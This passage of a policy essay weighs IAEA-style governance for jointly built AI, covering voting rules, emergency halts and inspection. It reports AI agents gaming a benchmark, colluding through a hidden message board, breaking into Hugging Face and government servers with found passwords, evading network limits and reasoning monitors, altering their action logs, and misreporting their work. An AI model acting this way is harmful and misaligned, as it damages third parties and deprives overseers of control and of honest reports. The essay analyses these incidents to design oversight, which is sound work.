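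The two initiators told journalists a little more about the institution. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb said he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because it carried the UN's name. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays his Politico interview, interpreted this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, two smaller groups of large economies, would take up the subject. UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France and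 India were not among the first signatories.

On 13 October more than 400 scientists published an open letter. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories propose that developers begin by keeping models with hacking abilities off outside networks. An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, would standardise safer ways of connecting these models. Developers would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the body would record the reports and eventually publish them.

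This body would have a narrower, more technical job than the IAEA. None of the letter's three recommendations includes a council of states, a voting rule or a power to stop a developer. A registry of accidents may not need these, since experts can discuss failures without a vote. But if a company did not report an incident, somebody would have to decide whether it had broken the rule, and for that the scientists would need something like the IAEA's Board.

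Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger body, an international "technology stability board". It would regulate the testing and release of models as well as collect incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Mark Robinson, a researcher unconnected with the Elders' call, has proposed an International AI Agency with a director general and a Board of Governors modelled on the IAEA's. The blog RCN America DC (2025) describes the agency as starting with about 70 staff, after a first agreement between the United States and China on AI in nuclear command systems. The blog presents the two offices as a source of legitimacy and does not specify their powers over each other.

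| Proposal | Task | Who could stop a training run or a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Inspect | The authority could restrict deployment, by an unstated procedure |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Build | Member states would ban all advanced development outside the consortium |
| Belfield's regulators and agency | Inspect | National regulators |
| Intelsat as a model | Build | The Board, by weighted votes, if it followed Intelsat's rules |
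| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Inspect | The treaty itself, above a fixed amount of computing |
| The leaders' call, September 2026 | Inspect | Nobody named, but states would meet |
| The scientists' letter, October 2026 | Set standards and record failures | Nobody named |
| Solomon's board, 2026 | Regulate | The board, through its control of releases |

*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, suggests a division of labour taken from the UN's work on cyber security. A small group of governmental experts drew up 11 norms of state behaviour by 2015, and a working group open to all members later gave the process wider legitimacy. The writer admits that the norms are still voluntary and that attacks on infrastructure continue. Another difficulty is that governments chose the experts, so the arrangement separates a small committee of states from a large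 one, whereas the IAEA separates states from an international staff.

The latest step was again a promise. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Both were among the leaders' requests in September. The pledge gives companies and governments something to do now, but it does not create the international institution.

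### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often start by pointing out that a trained AI model is a set of files, so a state could hand it over and keep a copy. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a state that hands over ten tonnes no longer has them. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible because developers work in secret, the technology has both civilian and military uses, and it spreads quickly into many other systems.

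Belfield replies that making a model is a tangible process, even if the finished model may be intangible. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of electricity and tens of millions of advanced chips. Inspectors could watch for that as they watch for uranium enrichment. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

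Monitoring data centres is a good way to oversee training but a weak safeguard afterwards, because it cannot recover a model that somebody has copied. Belfield therefore wants much better security, and in 2024 he wrote that no AI company could yet reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. A joint AI project would have staff from several countries and would be an even more attractive target. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

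The second objection is that private companies lead in AI, while governments made the first nuclear weapons and still control them. An agreement among states might therefore leave out the most important developers. But the IAEA also inspects commercial plants, and it relies on the state to make its companies admit inspectors. Belfield expects regulators to be concerned with only five to ten very large companies. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, treats the problem as primarily one between public authorities and private firms, not between East and West. On that view, governments share an interest in an inspectorate, whereas nuclear rivals did not.

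The objection still applies to expertise. Most of the people best able to judge a new model work for the company that made it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent access to its systems, at the level its own employees have. That would help, but a company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. An international inspectorate would need a legal right to that access and enough skilled people to use it.

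Disagreement about the danger is the most serious of the three objections. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the leading states agreed to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing would settle much of the remaining disagreement. Two years later, testing had produced alarming evidence but no consensus on what to do. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would not stifle the technology. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the EU's technology chief thought the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems. It also reported that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign their letter. LeCun regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures.

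Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, think the nuclear precedent is a reason for patience. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues see no similar basis for an AI treaty until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

Supporters answer that an international body can start before everyone has joined. The NUS article suggests a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies that gains legitimacy over time. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives two precedents for moving quickly. Governments created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and in 1989 they set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. Both examples are encouraging for a body that sets standards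 but less so for one that carries out inspections, because a coalition without the United States and China would have no right to enter the laboratories that build most of the leading models.

Hatz defends the comparison more broadly, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history even where AI is different. She says that finding out a policy would fail for AI is itself useful, and that the radical plans of the 1940s widen the range of options people are prepared to discuss. Her defence suits the IAEA's internal rules particularly well, because the question of whether a committee of governments should be able to overrule its own experts arises with software as much as with uranium.

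## Testing the division on a jointly built AI

Each of the five powers the IAEA divides has a counterpart in a joint AI project, though some fit badly. The governing body here is a council of member states, and the operator is the international staff who train, test, run and secure the system. The table's middle column describes the IAEA's practice. The right-hand column is inference, because none of the published proposals described above assigns all five powers.

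| Power | At the IAEA | In a joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Governments, mostly through the Board | The governing body |
| Choosing methods | The Director General's staff | The operator, except where a training method changes the goals |
| Ordering an emergency audit or halt | The Director General asks and the Board demands, but the state can still refuse | The operator's head, or independent inspectors, at once and without a vote |
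| Judging a breach | The Board | The governing body, on facts that the inspectors establish |
| Imposing consequences | Mainly the Security Council | The governing body, from a list it adopted in advance |

The third row differs most from the IAEA. A Director General must ask the state that controls a building for permission to enter it, whereas the head of an AI project controls the machines and can switch them off. The founders of a joint project would have to decide whether to leave that power with the operator.

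Only people and governments can commit a breach, because an AI system is not party to any agreement. If the system does something forbidden, that is a fault for engineers to repair. An operator might commit a breach by training a model without approval, or a member state might do so by secretly copying the model. The governing body could dismiss the operator's head fairly easily, but it would be much harder to punish a member that had the data centre on its territory.

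Writing about AI already supports some of this separation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a system for stopping dangerous training runs worldwide that keeps rule-making, enforcement and verification separate. AI companies have an internal version too. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board, though everyone in that chain belongs to the company that wants to sell the model.

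### A leading member wants to continue

Suppose that 20 states have built an AI system together and each has one vote. The leading member pays 40 per cent of the costs and hosts the data centre. The rules allow the system to use only the tools and networks its user has authorised. It exceeds its authorisation in nine of 200 tests. In one, it finds a password in a log file and uses it to open somebody else's server.

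The operator's head wants to halt training and find out why. The leading member wants to carry on, and it has an arguable case. The system behaved well in 191 tests, the other nine tasks may have been impossible to complete honestly, and a company outside the project is perhaps three months behind. Six members agree with the leading member, eight want a halt and five would rather not take sides.

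Under IAEA-style rules, the head requests a halt, but training continues until the governing body votes. The IAEA's Board has met within days of a war breaking out, but it took 16 days to back Blix's request to North Korea. When the AI's governing body meets, the halt passes by 8 votes to 7. If the leading member persuades one abstainer to vote against the halt, the vote is tied and the halt fails. The leading member pays 40 per cent of the bills, so it could probably persuade one.

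It would not need to if votes followed contributions, as they did at Intelsat. If the other 19 members shared the remaining 60 per cent equally, the leading member and its six allies would have about 59 per cent of the votes, and the eight supporters of a halt would have about 25 per cent.

The outcome changes under a rule like the one for challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The head would halt training before any vote, and the halt would stand unless three quarters of all members, 15 of the 20, voted to lift it. The leading member's side has 7 votes. Even with all five abstainers it would have only 12, so it would still need three of the states that wanted the halt. Under weighted voting it would also fall just short, because its side and the abstainers would together have 74.7 per cent of the vote.

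However, any six members could then keep the system off for good. One of them might have a rival project at home, or might have joined mainly to slow the leading member down. A government that foresaw this would hesitate to put its best laboratory into the project, and one that discovered it too late might withdraw and keep the data centre. To prevent this, the halt could expire after 30 days unless a simple majority renewed it. The leading member would have a month to find its extra vote, but the system would stay off during that time, and members would also have the results of a month's investigation to consider.

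A third possibility is to fix the criteria before training starts, as the Board did for releases from the fuel bank. Suppose the operator must halt training if the system exceeds its authorisation in more than 1 per cent of the tests, and may resume only after the system passes a new set. Nine failures in 200 tests is 4.5 per cent, so training would stop without a vote.

The leading member would then dispute the count. Its experts might argue that in eight of the nine tests, the instructions never clearly ruled out what the system did. If those eight drop out, the failure rate is 0.5 per cent and training continues. Staff who apply written definitions and publish their reasons could handle this dispute over how to classify test results better than a council could, but only if the leading member cannot quietly pressure them. The members would also have to protect the 1 per cent limit. If a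 simple majority could change it to 5 per cent, the leading member would try that next, so changing a criterion should take as large a majority as lifting a halt.

Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that tests for dangerous abilities can serve as the main trigger, because such tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for. They prefer a limit on the computing power used in training, which an expert panel would revise as techniques improve. Computing power leaves less room for argument than "authorisation", but a limit on it would do nothing here, because the members had already agreed to build a system of this size. Either kind of fixed criteria would also need a discretionary power to halt, for problems the criteria missed.

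### The attack on Hugging Face

Something close to the imagined fault happened in 2026, on a much larger scale. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent, meaning a copy of a model, was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the events, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds the contact of 17 July.

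| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store, and OpenAI's security team opens an incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages, but the agents start a new message board |
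| 10 July | An agent finds passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks, with agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers and taking more passwords |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
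| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini reports that they identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make the answers look honest. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether answers looked honest.

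### The operator reports on itself

IAEA inspectors gained credit when they found a mismatch in North Korea's plutonium, but an operator that finds its system has broken into other people's servers has discovered its own mistake. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the habit of probing the test environment for ways round the rules. It had not run its monitoring system on these tests, although it estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It had also restarted the tests in July without understanding what the message board meant. The head of a joint project who reported such failures to 20 governments might be giving them grounds to dismiss him.

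The best reply is to divide the staff. A joint project's governing body could separately appoint the head of an inspection office, who would not answer to the people building the system. Belfield goes further and puts the builder and the inspector in different organisations.

OpenAI's use of METR and Redwood shows what such an office could do and what it would need. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and published 91 pages of analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a restriction that no serious nuclear inspectorate would accept from a state. This left out May and June, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led it to act sooner.

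Inspectors in a joint project would need to set their own questions and have a legal right of access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants US law to require the kind of access his company promised in September, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which summarises his essay of 30 November. Inspectors who work in the same building as the developers for years may start to think like them, so the governing body would have to rotate the inspectors or check their work from outside.

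### When the method decides the goal

Inspecting a reactor once a year instead of four times changes the chance of catching a diversion, but the state's obligations stay the same. In AI, the training method can change the goal itself, because a system learns to pursue whatever its training rewards. An engineer who designs the rewards partly decides what the system will try to do, regardless of any resolution the members have passed.

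A small invented example shows how. Suppose the governing body has ruled that the system must never exceed its authorisation. In training, the operator gives it 1 point for finishing a task and nothing for stopping to ask permission. When the permitted route is blocked, a forbidden shortcut works half the time. Monitors catch the shortcut one time in ten, at a cost of 2 points. On average, the shortcut earns:

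(0.5 × 1) − (0.1 × 2) = 0.3 points.

The system gets no points for stopping, so training pushes it towards the shortcut. If the operator gives 0.4 points for stopping, training pushes it towards stopping instead. That number may matter more than the resolution, though no government would expect to vote on it.

OpenAI has met this problem in practice. It trained agents to work together on shared tasks, and it believes this unintentionally led agents with separate tasks to communicate. It is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. A related trade-off appeared in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a task, but also less reliable at staying within the limits users set. Saachi Jain,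 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was difficult to find. A government could reasonably regard a model's persistence as a political choice about how much risk to accept for how much usefulness, even though it can look like a technical setting.

Governments can control that choice without designing the training. They could decide how many unfinished tasks they would tolerate to prevent one unauthorised act, and require tests that measure both. They could also list the changes of method that need their approval. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, describes a working example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-based medical device file a plan that specifies acceptable future changes. The maker may make those changes, but any other change goes back to the regulator. The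 IAEA reached a looser arrangement in 2014, when the Secretariat kept its State-level method but accepted written limits on the factors it could consider.

This works for trade-offs that somebody has foreseen. It would probably not have prevented the message board, since a council asked to approve cooperation between agents on the same task would have had little reason to object. The governing body would discover some of the effects of a training method only from tests run after training.

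### Stopping takes minutes and restarting takes weeks

The agents attacked Hugging Face over three days in July, and OpenAI took another week to find out. The IAEA's Board has no regular meeting between June and September, so a governing body on that calendar would have learned about the attack long after it ended.

But even a council in permanent session would have had nothing to vote on before 20 July, because nobody had told OpenAI's leaders that its agents were involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. The delay came from poor detection and poor communication between teams, at a company that could stop a test without consulting any government.

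Later cases went better. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to train offline, got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, was at least as quick on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests of an OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing. A government institute can evidently act fast if the people watching the system are also allowed to stop it.

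So the governing body should leave emergency halts to the staff, who can apply a rule it has approved in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a suitable rule that OpenAI adopted after the attack. Monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision, but the IAEA offers no precedent for delegating that much.

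A decision to restart can wait for the members, because nothing dangerous happens while they deliberate. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models again after the September incident and had only recently resumed by mid-November, with the models cut off from the internet. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A council of governments could meet within any of those periods.

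The restart may also be the decision that most needs a second opinion. OpenAI resumed its tests once it had rebuilt the software store, and agents were attacking Hugging Face within days. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know what another team had seen in May. If they had needed approval from someone outside the project, that person might have asked what else the agents had been doing. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

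### Can the governors check what they hear?

Rost argues that inspecting AI differs from inspecting nuclear material because testing an AI system's abilities may require a tester of comparable ability, whereas an inspector can weigh uranium without being as capable as the people who enriched it. Tests can show that a system can do something dangerous, but they cannot prove that it can't. Unlike a centrifuge, an AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently. Rost cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

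The problem has been getting worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's documentation for two models released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In July, some of OpenAI's agents had altered the records of their own actions. An operator could therefore mislead the governors unintentionally, even if it told them everything it knew.

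It could also be slow to tell them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into an Australian government website and three more government systems. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that Australian authorities criticised the company for not informing them until almost three months later.

Outside experts and a duty to report quickly would help with slowness and dishonesty, but less with an operator that is honestly mistaken. In that case, it would be better for the governors to ask the operator to show that the system is safe enough than to have to prove it dangerous themselves. Engineers in other hazardous industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The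 governing body could pay a rival team to attack the argument, and the operator would have to fix any flaws the team found before running the system again.

Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement may be the part of the agency's texts most worth copying for a jointly built AI. It lets the Board act without proof of diversion. OpenAI applied similar logic to itself in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming Astra model, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

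The leading member in the imagined case would object that nobody can ever fully verify an advanced AI system, so a strict version of this rule would keep it switched off for ever. The objection is fair, and the members would have to agree beforehand how much assurance is enough. Rost doubts that even full access to a model and its training records gives overseers what they need. But he also says his six cases cannot separate the effect of powerful systems from that of weak institutions. The arrangements he examined for the most powerful systems were voluntary, and nobody has yet tried a strong inspectorate on those systems.

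### GPT-6.1 Astra and the case for the IAEA's model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised task without checking back, and had not always accurately disclosed what it had done. This was much the same fault as in the imagined project, and OpenAI dealt with it alone.

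Supporters of leaving such decisions to developers can cite this case as a strong example. The people who knew the model best judged that it was not good enough, and the company gave up a launch planned for the following month without having to persuade any foreign ministry. In the imagined project, a leading member with one more ally could have kept the system in training.

However, OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard, judged the result and decided what to do next. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says this model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports, a fault similar to one that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating GPT-6.2 Astra differently from GPT-6.1, but it did not need any government to accept those reasons.

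OpenAI's caution did not bind other companies either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that by late November, people at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt. Amodei now wants a law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

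An IAEA-style division would give a joint project three protections that OpenAI's decision lacked. First, it would protect the factual findings by barring staff from taking instructions from any single government. The state that pays 40 per cent of the budget would have no right to tell them to reclassify eight failed tests. ElBaradei's reports on Iraq in 2003 show that international staff can contradict their agency's most powerful member under great pressure.

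As a second protection, a joint project should require a recorded vote to lift a halt. The leading member could then restart training only if other governments publicly voted for it, and their ministers might later have to explain why. The IAEA is an imperfect model for this, because its Board often decides without a vote.

As a third protection, the people who run the tests would not decide what to do about the results. A tester who knows that one more failure will end the project, and perhaps his colleagues' jobs, has a reason to test less thoroughly. Governments on the IAEA's Board have held back findings for a similar reason. Fixed criteria bring back some of this problem, because a set number of failures automatically stops training. The members could limit the temptation by making the automatic step mild, such as a pause of a few weeks, and voting on anything harsher.

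The leading member's point about the company three months behind remains unanswered. A joint project can halt only its own system. Unless its members have also agreed to restrain outside developers, the competitor will get closer with each week of a halt, and the governments that voted for the halt will face growing pressure to lift it.
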